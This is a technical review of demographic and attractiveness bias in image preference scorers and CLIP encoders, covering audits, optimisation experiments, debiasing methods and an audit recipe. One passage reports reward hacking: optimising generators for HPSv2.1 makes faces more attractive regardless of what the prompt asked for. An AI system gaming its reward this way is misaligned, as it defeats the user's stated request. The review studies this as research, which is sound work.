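Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, ran an early audit of this kind. They edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study to vary attributes such as age, race and gender, then measured how evenly each scorer rated the versions. One of their measures was

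$$\text{NDS} = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where μ is the mean of the scores and σ their standard deviation. HPSv2.1 got 77.9% and PickScore 66.5%, so HPSv2.1 looked fairer. But a preference model's scores have no natural zero, and this measure depends on where the zero is. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.59, while scores of 11, 12 and 13 give 0.93, although the gaps are the same. The measure also doesn't show which group a scorer favours.

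Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also measured the direction. They used three collections of synthetic counterfactual images. CausalFace varies the race, gender, age and pose of faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in various occupations, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and settings. They compared CLIP, PickScore, ImageReward, HPS (from the HPSv2 family) and VQAScore, which is a vision-language model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows the text. Their prompts, such as "A photo of a trustworthy person" or "A photo of a nurse", covered many adjectives and occupations.

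They rescaled each scorer's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a regression for each prompt:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the average score is 0.3 for white men, 0.1 for white women, 0.0 for Black men and −0.4 for Black women. With white men as the reference group, the gender coefficient is −0.2 and the race coefficient is −0.3. Adding both to 0.3 gives a predicted average of −0.2 for Black women. Their actual average is 0.2 lower, so the interaction coefficient β₃ is −0.2, a penalty that applies only to people who are both Black and female.

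In the second analysis, the researchers ranked the images in each matched set by score, then averaged each racial group's ranks over all sets. These averages show how consistently a scorer favours a group but not by how much, since a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 1.

In the regressions, occupations made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps, averaged across the scorers, though this count would be more informative alongside the share of all prompts that name an occupation. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and women's faces for jobs held mostly by women. Men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mainly by women, but the reverse did not happen.

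The effects were strongest on CausalFace, whose pictures show only a face, and weaker on SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and workplaces also indicate the person's job. Tests on portraits may therefore overstate a scorer's bias on pictures with more context.

HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "A photo of a dishonest person". Their bias therefore seems to come mostly from the part of the score that depends only on the image, so rewording the prompt would do little to correct it. VQAScore ranked white people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones, which suggests that its bias depends on the prompt's description of the person. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

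These comparisons depend on how well the images are matched. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that images in a set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that attributes such as facial expression, lighting and pose changed CLIP's embeddings of CausalFace images about as much as race, gender and age did. Random differences average out over many sets, but systematic ones remain, for example if a generator adds earrings to most of its images of women.

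### Optimising images for a high score

Abdel Magid and colleagues then tested what happens when a program maximises these scores. They ran ReNO, which adjusts a one-step generator's starting noise, for 100 steps with each of three generators.

The first test measured sexualisation. The prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women from six ethnic groups in 35 everyday situations, such as riding a bike or holding a book. An NSFW detector sorted each image into one of four levels, and the researchers counted every level above "neutral" as NSFW. They also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, leaving the face out of the numerator:

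$$\text{skin exposure} = \frac{A_{\text{body skin}}}{A_{\text{body skin}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

where each A is an area in pixels.

PickScore had the largest effect. On average, optimising for it raised the NSFW rate by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The rate includes images flagged at the "low" level, so the share of explicit images may have risen by less.

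Part of the gender gap could come from the detector, since NSFW classifiers often have a higher false-positive rate for women than for men. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* found the same bias on artworks in two of three classifiers. Comparing each image with its own earlier version removes any constant bias, but the detector's score could still rise more for a woman's bare shoulders than for a man's. The skin measure is better evidence because it involves no judgement about what is sexual, and PickScore increased it 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Jena and colleagues noticed that training a generator on PickScore produced more NSFW images than training it on HPSv2, even from harmless prompts.

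The second test measured changes in race and gender. Its prompts, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", mentioned neither. Generators rarely produce varied people from such prompts, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would. For each combination of race, gender and occupation, they made three reference pictures from a prompt that stated all three. They then adjusted the noise until the neutral prompt gave a similar picture, and ran ReNO from that noise.

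The table shows the percentage of images that a classifier labelled white after optimisation. "Incompression" is a baseline reward that depends only on how much fine detail an image has. The last column gives the white share of all 1,800 images, calculated from the other columns and the group sizes. This share was 62% before optimisation.

| Reward | Asian at start (147) | Black at start (461) | Latino at start (78) | White at start (1,114) | All images |
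|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompression | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 | 61 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 | 44 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 | 54 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 | 67 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 | 90 |
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 95 |

HPS and ImageReward turned more than 80% of the images of Black people into images that the classifier labelled white. This matches their rankings, which placed white people highest. But PickScore and the aesthetic predictor made the set as a whole less white, and PickScore turned 16% of the images of white people into ones labelled Black.

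Gender changed as well. With ImageReward, 39% of the images of women became images labelled male, and 10% changed in the other direction. With CLIP, the figures were 26% and 13%, and with the baseline reward they were 9% and 3%.

### The race labels and the neutral baseline

These results depend on a classifier built from CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged the CLIP embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender, within each of eight groups. They then labeled each generated image with the group whose average was closest to the image's embedding. Because generated people have no identity of their own, the labels describe only which group they resemble.

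Several audits suggest that demographic classifiers can be accurate on generated faces, but accuracy varies by tool. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 1,832 faces from prompts that specified everyone's race and gender. FairFace, a widely used classifier, and a CLIP-based one were right about race 95% to 96% of the time, and DeepFace was right 88% of the time. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found that DeepFace tended to label too many people white in four of six occupations. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found single vision-language models so unstable at this task that the team combined the answers of three.

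Random classifier errors can't explain the large shifts. Suppose the classifier labels 5% of Black faces as white and 5% of white faces as Black. If a share q of the images really changed, it would label 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) of the images white. For HPS the observed share was 86.1%, which gives a q of 90%, so these errors would make the shift look smaller than it is. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses a similar argument to defend its audit. Classifier error could explain its results only if FairFace mislabeled a large share of non-white faces as white, but the checks on synthetic faces showed almost no confusion between Asian and white faces.

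An error that the optimisation itself causes would be more serious. CLIP's embedding covers the whole picture, including lighting and background, so a change in rendering style could move an image towards the white group's average without changing the person as much. HPS is also a CLIP model, so it may share the classifier's mistakes. People could check for this by labelling a sample of images from before and after optimisation, without knowing which was which.

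The baseline shows how often labels change when the reward has learned nothing about people. Under it, the label changed to white for a third of the Latino images, so those labels change easily. The same happened to 10.4% of the Black images, compared with 86.1% under HPS. For PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, most of the shifts towards white are about as large as the baseline's, so they are not evidence that either scorer favours white labels.

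The paper's main text describes the baseline as a reward for more fine detail, but the formula in its supplement rewards less detail, so it is unclear which was used. Neither version depends on race, but smoothing a face could affect the classifier differently from adding texture to it.

The baseline also doesn't control for how far each reward moved the images. The starting noise was unusual, and a large change in any direction might restore the generator's tendency to show white people. However, Abdel Magid and colleagues also searched for images that minimised each reward. Maximising HPS turned 86.1% of the images of Black people into images of white people, compared with 23.6% when minimising it. Minimising HPS turned 16.2% of the images of white people into images of Black people, compared with 0.2% when maximising it. Some of the drift may therefore come from the generator, but most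 of it depends on whether HPS is maximised or minimised.

All of this evidence comes from noise optimisation with one-step generators. It doesn't show how large the shift would be after ordinary reward training with a KL penalty, or in best-of-4 selection.

### Can software measure skin tone?

Measuring skin tone would avoid sorting people into races. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which comes from dermatology:

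$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi}$$

L* is the skin's lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b* measures how yellow rather than blue it is. A higher ITA means lighter skin. For example, skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of 45°.

An ITA computed from a photo depends on the lighting as well as the person's skin. If dimmer light lowers the same person's L* to 58 and leaves b* unchanged, the ITA falls to 28°. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) makes this point about pictures taken in unknown lighting. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried skin-tone classification but rejected it because the estimates were very sensitive to the lighting and shading in generated images. They add that skin tone leaves out other cues such as hair texture.

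Make-up causes a similar problem. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial generators, measured darker skin on generated women than on generated men. The researchers suggest that blush, contouring and warm-toned make-up explain much of the difference.

*Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) and *TrustSkin* (2025) propose measuring skin's hue, from red to yellow, as well as its lightness. This distinguishes people whose skin is equally light but has different undertones, which ITA can't do reliably. Lighting still affects the result, because lightness is one of the two measurements.

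Portrait-editing audits can compare two images of the same person instead. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) used two vision-language models to rate each edit for changes in skin tone, race, gender and age on five-point scales. It treated the ratings as evidence about groups, not individuals, and checked the main patterns against human judgements.

### Changing one attribute within an image

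An auditor can also edit the picture and compare the new score with the old one, so that lighting, pose and background otherwise stay the same. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) applied this method to the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward.

Xu used 210 real photographs from the FairFace dataset and 54 synthetic faces made with SDXL. A program raised or lowered L* in the skin area by 5, 10 or 15 points and blended the edges. With the original, this gave seven versions of each face. For image i and a lightness change d, the result is

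$$\Delta_i(d) = \text{score}_i(d) - \text{score}_i(0)$$

If both lighter and darker versions lose points, the scorer penalises the change itself. If the lighter versions lose more than the darker ones, or the reverse, the scorer has a directional preference, which Xu calls asymmetry.

Xu also simulated best-of-4 selection and recorded the ITA of each winner, then subtracted the average ITA of randomly picked candidates, because an uneven pool could otherwise look like bias in the scorer.

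In the table, a positive asymmetry means lighter versions scored higher than darker ones, and a negative shift means selection favoured darker skin. "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Best-of-4 shift, synthetic | Best-of-4 shift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° (n.s.) |
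| PickScore | −0.051 (n.s.) | −0.008 (n.s.) | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 (n.s.) | +0.016 (n.s.) | −0.2° (n.s.) | −1.3° (n.s.) |

On synthetic faces, the aesthetic predictor appeared to score darker skin much higher. On real faces it scored lighter skin higher, but the gap was 6.5 times smaller and no longer affected selection. HPSv2's skin-tone gap also reversed, while PickScore's effect on selection only shrank. Xu counts four clear reversals among twelve comparisons and describes the general finding as synthetic results not carrying over to photographs.

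The cause is less clear. Xu attributes the synthetic result mainly to other features that SDXL changes along with skin tone, such as composition and lighting. These could affect a choice between different pictures, but they can't directly explain the asymmetry, which comes from comparing versions of the same picture. SDXL's faces may start out brighter than photographs, which would make lightening them more harmful. The synthetic sample was also narrow, with only nine combinations of scene and random seed, each in six skin tones.

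On real photographs, the aesthetic predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores near the original skin lightness and lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. To test whether it was specific to skin, Xu added placebo edits that changed the lightness of everything except the skin by the same amounts. The penalty for these edits was 0.81 times the penalty for skin edits with the aesthetic predictor and 1.22 times with PickScore, and neither difference was statistically significant.

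The other placebo edits limit the claim. The aesthetic predictor penalised blurring about six times as much as the skin edits, whereas PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred images. ImageReward gave higher scores to images with altered hues. Only the aesthetic predictor penalised all four kinds of edit, and HPSv2 penalised none. The background and skin edits also both make a face look wrongly lit for its surroundings. Changing the lightness of the whole picture would test whether that mismatch causes the penalty.

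HPSv2's scores cover a very narrow range, so small differences can matter, although Xu describes its response as negligible because the numbers are so small. Best-of-4 selection depends only on the order of the scores, and HPSv2 had the second-largest shift in that test on synthetic faces and the largest on real ones. Auditors should standardise scores before comparing scorers, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did.

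Some attributes can't be edited this way. When Xu widened or narrowed people's bodies, the scores fell as visible distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) but had almost no correlation with body width (0.004). Xu therefore makes no claim about body bias and proposes three conditions for this kind of audit. The edit must leave the rest of the picture unchanged, it must add almost no flaws, and a reliable measure of the attribute must exist. ITA met the last condition for edits within a picture, where it rose with the lightness change in about 98% of faces. That result doesn't show that ITA can reliably compare two people in different light.

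In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) studied attractiveness bias by varying 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 portraits and correlating the strength of each edit with the score. They used a neural network to make the edits, which simple pixel changes can't produce. The network may make some edits more cleanly than others, so they repeated part of the test on unedited photographs.

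### Are the two studies complementary?

Xu calls the two audits "complementary, not corrective". Abdel Magid and colleagues compared people of different perceived races, while Xu changed only skin lightness. Changing L* by 15 points doesn't alter hair or facial structure, so Xu doesn't claim to confirm or refute the racial rankings. Xu also says the gap between real and synthetic faces measures the problem that led Abdel Magid and colleagues to decide against using skin tone.

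The results suggest that the two audits measure different things. On synthetic faces, HPSv2 selected skin that was 14° darker, yet optimising for HPS turned most Black people white. ImageReward showed no significant preference on skin lightness, but optimising for it turned 80% of the images of Black people white. A higher score for lighter skin does not by itself explain these changes. A scorer could pass Xu's test and still change the race of most of the people in a generator's images when the generator is optimised for it.

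But Xu claims more in the title than the design can establish. Suppose a scorer gives every photograph of a white person 6 and every photograph of a Black person 5, and takes off 0.1 for any edit. Xu's test would find the same 0.1 penalty for both groups, because the subtraction removes the one-point gap. The experiment can show how a scorer responds to lightness, but it can't rule out a preference between groups.

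Xu also concludes that audits limited to synthetic images get both the direction and the size of bias wrong. If that held for race in general, it would cast doubt on the rankings by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which come entirely from synthetic images. Neither study tests whether it does. A test would require running the regression on real portraits, taken in the same light and pose, of people who have stated their own race.

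The results on synthetic images matter most when the scorer will rank generated pictures. If it gives higher scores to darker faces in such pictures, a service that uses it to pick the best of four will show those faces more often, even if the cause is a quirk of rendering. The results on photographs matter more for filtering photographs for a training set.

### An audit recipe

The steps below combine the two designs. The sample sizes are suggestions.

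1. Write down the groups, prompts and comparisons before scoring anything. Include neutral prompts, positive and negative descriptions, and occupations.
2. Collect at least 200 matched sets of synthetic images, made with the generator that the scorer will serve, and a similar number of real portraits. The portraits should have self-reported race and gender and uniform lighting.
3. Standardise the scores and run the regression separately on real and synthetic images. If differences within matched pairs have a standard deviation of 1, then 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.14. To see what a gap of d standard deviations means in practice, calculate how often an image from the favoured group would beat one from the other group:

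$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula assumes scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 0.2 gives 56%, and a gap of 0.5 gives 64%.

4. Edit one attribute within each image, in both directions and by several amounts. Add placebo edits of the background and the whole picture, plus a blur. If the placebos change the score as much as the real edit does, the result isn't evidence of a preference about that attribute.
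5. Simulate the selection that the service will use, and compare the winners with images picked at random from the same candidates. If a quarter of the candidates show Black people, 400 random picks will contain between 21% and 29% about 95% of the time.
6. Optimise images for the score, against it and for a reward that ignores people. Check that the three runs change the images by similar amounts. Have people label at least 100 of the images before and after optimisation, in random order, and compare their labels with the classifier's.
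7. Correct for the number of tests. With 200 prompts and no real bias, about ten would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It then accepts the first k results. With α at 0.05, about 5% of the accepted results should be false on average. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and five above 0.05. The first five pass without correction, but only the first three pass with it.

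8. Test for any difference among the groups before reporting the largest one. Xu's photographs covered seven groups, which makes 21 pairs. For the aesthetic predictor, the most different pair had a p-value of 0.014, but a test across all seven groups found no significant difference. Only HPSv2's response to lightness differed reliably between groups. With about 30 photographs per group, Xu could have missed smaller differences in the other scorers, so an auditor who finds nothing should also report the smallest difference that the test could have detected.

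## How bias passes from encoders and raters to generated images

Audits such as those by Abdel Magid and colleagues and by Xu show how scorers respond to the people in a picture, but not where the response comes from. A developer needs to know the source, because better captions won't correct a bias that came from human raters. An encoder can learn bias from web data and pass it to a generator when it encodes prompts or scores images. A preference model can also learn bias from the raters whose choices between images it is trained on.

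### From web captions into the encoder

Researchers reported biased associations in CLIP before anyone could trace them to training data. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which CLIP matched pictures of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". It also cites a 2023 report by Wolfe and colleagues that contrastive models trained on web data show sexual objectification bias.

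Tracing such a bias requires knowing who appears in the training images. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the apparent gender and race, which may differ from how people identify, of 200 million people in LAION-400M, an early LAION dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. About 42% look like men and 35% like women. About 28% look white, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group, but for more than half of the people the classifier could not assign a race.

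The captions also link some groups with crime. In images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men is 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of Black people is 51% higher, the share of Middle Eastern people is about three times as high, and the share of white people is 22% lower.

To find out how much of the gender imbalance reaches CLIP, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word they calculated the share of women among the images captioned with it, using only images that show just women or just men. Then they measured CLIP's own association between the word c and gender:

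$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x, c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y, c)}{\text{standard deviation of all these cosines}}$$

F is a set of images of women and M is a set of images of men. If the word "sailor" has an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with the images in F and 0.22 with those in M, and the standard deviation is 0.02, then d is (0.20 − 0.22) / 0.02 = −1.

A straight line through the 2,261 points explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias. The fit was best when the test images came from LAION-400M itself. Girrbach and colleagues also generated 742,000 images with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The captions explained 63% to 64% of the variation in how often each word produced images of women.

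These percentages measure how well the captions predict which gender each word leans towards, not how strongly it leans. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the line would fit just as well. The result is also a correlation, because nobody retrained CLIP on altered captions. Still, CLIP learned from these pairs, so the evidence that its gender bias comes largely from the data is fairly strong. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who don't look white. Dataset cut-offs probably affect this bias too, because they change which people appear with which words.

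### Does bias in CLIP predict bias in later models?

Ramos and colleagues tested whether a more biased CLIP model makes the system built on it more biased. They chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model through a small trained network, leaving CLIP and the language model unchanged. The combined systems then answered questions about pictures and wrote captions.

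None of the 28 rank correlations between bias in the original CLIP models and bias in the finished systems was statistically significant. The correlations used several measures of gender, skin-tone and ethnicity bias, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

This weakens the case that bias in CLIP always carries over, but the study covered only ten models. With ten points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

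Ramos and colleagues think that the connecting network removes most of the differences between CLIP models as it learns to fit the language model. They compared how the models arrange the same set of images and found that the average similarity rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it.

That explanation doesn't apply to a raw CLIP score, because no connecting network comes between the embeddings and the score. According to Ramos and colleagues, Ghate and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's biases affect tasks it isn't further trained for. Preference models such as PickScore are an intermediate case, because training on human choices changes the encoder.

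The measured bias also depends heavily on the test images. Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models on a whole photo collection and on groups of similar photos within it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures of guitars. The least biased encoder on a general benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a particular service.

### Through the text encoder

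Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, receive the prompt as embeddings from a CLIP text encoder. If the embedding of "nurse" is very close to that of "female nurse", the generator can hardly treat the two prompts differently. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, turn this intuition into a bound:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{b},\, p_{a+b}) \le \sqrt{T}\,L\,\|e(b) - e(a+b)\|$$

Here b is the plain prompt, a + b is the prompt with a gender added, and e is the text encoder. T is the length of the denoising process, and L limits how strongly the generator's network responds to a change in the embedding. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two prompts give to the same set of images. If the right-hand side is 0.1 and "female nurse" always produces women, then "nurse" must produce women at least 90% of the time.

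Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings have to be extremely close for the bound to matter. In CLIP, the cosine between "nurse" and "female nurse" is 0.973, compared with 0.951 for "male nurse". For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.973 means a distance of 0.23, so the bound rules nothing out unless √T·L is below about 4.3. Kuchlous and colleagues don't report L for any real generator.

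In a more informative experiment, they trained a small diffusion model on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and other people, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. They encoded the prompts with an older set of word embeddings, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man".

| Prompt | Women in training images | Women in usable generated images |
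|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 50% | 59.6% of 109 |
| "person" | 50% | 50.4% of 139 |
| "philosopher" | 50% | 44.6% of 130 |

The gap of 15 percentage points between nurses and philosophers is larger than chance would usually produce, but the result for philosophers alone is not. The generator was also very simple. It made pictures of 64 × 64 pixels and did not use CLIP. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that biased embeddings can skew a generator even when its training images are balanced. Kuchlous and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 146 professions and found only a mild correlation between bias in CLIP's text embeddings and bias in the pictures.

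### Through the CLIP score

The CLIP score can reward an unbalanced generator directly. If pictures of men score higher on average than pictures of women for a prompt, a generator gets the highest average score by showing only men.

Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored each one against both "doctor" and "nurse".

| Prompt | Men | Women |
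|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 |

Using the same photographs for both prompts helps rule out image quality as the cause of the gap. If the pictures of men were clearer, they would score higher on both prompts, but they score higher only on "doctor". Clothing could still explain part of the gap, for example if more of the women wore nurses' uniforms.

In a table from Kuchlous and colleagues, a generator showing only male doctors and only female nurses averages 0.817 over the two prompts, about 2.5% higher than a balanced generator's 0.796. They write that the difference is over 5%, but that figure fits a comparison with a generator showing only female doctors and only male nurses, which averages 0.776.

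A small difference in scores can affect the results when a program searches for high-scoring images. For "nurse", pictures of women score 0.061 higher on average than pictures of men, so best-of-n selection would favour pictures of women. But the evidence covers only two occupations, and Kuchlous and colleagues did not use the score to select images or train a generator.

They also propose a repair that leaves CLIP unchanged. The program scores each picture against several versions of the prompt, each naming a different group, and keeps the highest score:

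$$s(x) = \max_a\, \text{CLIP}(x,\ a + b)$$

One method scores a picture of a male nurse against "male nurse" rather than "nurse". In a test of this method, the average score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. The method needs a suitable list of groups for each prompt, and it can still favour one group if "female nurse" matches pictures of women better than "male nurse" matches pictures of men. It also does not push a generator to become more balanced, because it only removes a reward for imbalance.

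### Removing bias from both encoders

A more general repair changes the embeddings. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, found that CLIP's image and text encoders have different biases. Correcting only one encoder can therefore make images match their captions less well.

Their method adds a small network B after both encoders. It estimates the part of an embedding that carries gender, race or age and subtracts it:

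$$u' = u - B(u), \qquad t' = t - B(t)$$

The network learns to remove similar information from images and captions. It also learns to give "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer" nearly the same text embedding, while keeping CLIP's original matches between captions and images.

Zhang and colleagues measured bias by searching a collection of photographs with neutral descriptions. Let f_a be group a's share of the top results and f′_a its share of the whole collection. The measure, MaxSkew, is

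$$\max_a\, \log\frac{f_a}{f'_a}$$

On faces from FairFace, their method reduced gender skew from 0.218 to 0.080 for one version of CLIP, so the favoured gender's share of the results fell from 24% above its share of the collection to 8% above. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.3% to 68.1%. An earlier method that corrected only the text embeddings reduced the skew to 0.161 but lowered accuracy to 65.1%.

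On full-body photographs, though, the skew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. Zhang and colleagues had trained the network on faces, and full-body pictures contain other cues, such as clothing. Good results on portraits therefore may not carry over to a generator that shows people at work.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, correct for bias only in searches that seem to need it. Their method finds the best match for a description, then compares the match's score for that description with its average score for a set of demographic prompts. If the difference is less than 0.02, the method treats the search as sensitive and adjusts the text encoder to favour underrepresented groups. It restores the original encoder after each search.

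With this method, gender skew on the full-body photographs fell from 0.478 to 0.053, but age skew barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.742. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 70.4%, probably in part because a larger CLIP model guides the adjustment. The method balances a pool of up to 1,024 candidates, so it suits image search better than scoring a single picture. Both teams tested search and classification, not image generation, so the effect of either method on a generator is unknown.

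### From raters into preference models

Human raters can introduce a bias that the encoder didn't have. Mannering and colleagues found that people tend to rank images of attractive faces higher. Their 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They were told that every picture was AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, all of them rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

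The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so generator flaws could not affect the result. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, for both quality (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006). Because they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

Mannering and colleagues then simulated a public leaderboard like LMArena, which turns users' choices between two images into an Elo rating for each generator. They treated the real photographs and the AI pictures as two competitors and used the participants' rankings to decide each match.

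| Faces compared | Average attractiveness, real and AI | Elo rating, real | Elo rating, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer real faces, attractive AI faces | 34.1 and 67.9 | 1438 | 1562 |
| Attractive real faces, plainer AI faces | 63.5 and 53.7 | 1506 | 1494 |

A lead of 124 points means people would choose the attractive AI face about 67% of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. Mannering and colleagues selected these pairs deliberately, so the simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, not that it has distorted LMArena by this amount.

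The easiest fix is to reword the instructions, which helps somewhat but leaves most of the bias in place. The bias was smaller when participants judged quality instead of aesthetics (one-sided p = 0.028), although a two-sided test would give about 0.056. In the simulation, the lead of the attractive AI faces fell only from 131 points to 117.

### What preference models reward in a face

Mannering and colleagues tested whether scorers learn this bias by using them to score portraits with edited facial attributes against the caption "a photo of a face". The second column of the table shows how strongly the score rose with the "attractive" edit. MPS is another scorer trained on human choices, and HPSv2.1 is an updated version of HPSv2.

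| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| Aesthetic predictor | not among its top five | blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | not among its top five | heavy makeup (−0.33) |

Plain CLIP shows a different pattern, with lower scores for makeup, lipstick and necklaces. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP models, so their preference for attractive faces probably comes from the human choices they were then trained on. The aesthetic predictor was also trained on human ratings, but of photographs in general, and it does not seem to have learned the same preference. The kind of images and the question raters answer may therefore matter too.

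ImageReward's developers told raters to judge text match, fidelity and harmlessness, and had them describe each image before ranking. Mannering and colleagues suggest this as one reason why ImageReward has a weaker preference for attractive faces. But ImageReward also has a different base network, so the comparison can't show whether the instructions weakened the bias. ImageReward can still be unfair in other ways, as Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising for it turned most Black people in the images white.

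HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in two datasets of unedited photographs. This is weaker than the result from edited faces, but editing flaws can't explain it. More detailed captions reduced the correlation for most scorers but removed it only for ImageReward.

### When the score overrides the prompt

Mannering and colleagues next used HPSv2.1 to steer generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They ran ReNO for 20 steps and made 5,000 images with each generator. A separate model, which they had trained on people's ratings of real photographs, estimated attractiveness from 0 to 1.

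| Generator | Attractiveness before | Attractiveness after | HPSv2.1 before | HPSv2.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 0.348 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.309 |

PixArt-α's images matched the prompt before optimisation. During optimisation, the score rose while the images moved away from the prompt, which is reward hacking if the goal is to match the prompt. In a smaller test with three prompts, faces became more attractive whether the prompt was for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Of the 300 people in that test, 61 changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Nearly all changes in apparent age made people look younger.

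Ordinary reward training had a similar effect. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. In both models, average attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds. With PickScore, generated people who had not looked white before training often did afterward. All of these measurements come from classifiers rather than human raters.

### Video models tuned on human preferences

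Cai and colleagues traced gender bias from human choices to generated videos. In HPSv2's training data, people tended to prefer pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, they tended to prefer pictures of women for 11 of 18 activities, a split that could easily be chance.

Each scorer's gender lean is its average standardised score for generated pictures of men minus its average for pictures of women doing the same things. CLIP's lean was −0.07, while the original HPSv2's was +0.60. Training on human choices had therefore created a strong lean towards men that the encoder did not have.

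Finally, they trained a video generator on each score and tested it with prompts for 42 activities. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos. In a check against human judges, the models' labels matched the majority view on 99% of videos for gender and 83% for ethnicity. The table converts the published bias scores into percentages.

| Reward | Gender lean of the reward | Men in videos | White people in videos |
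|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Scorer trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% | – |
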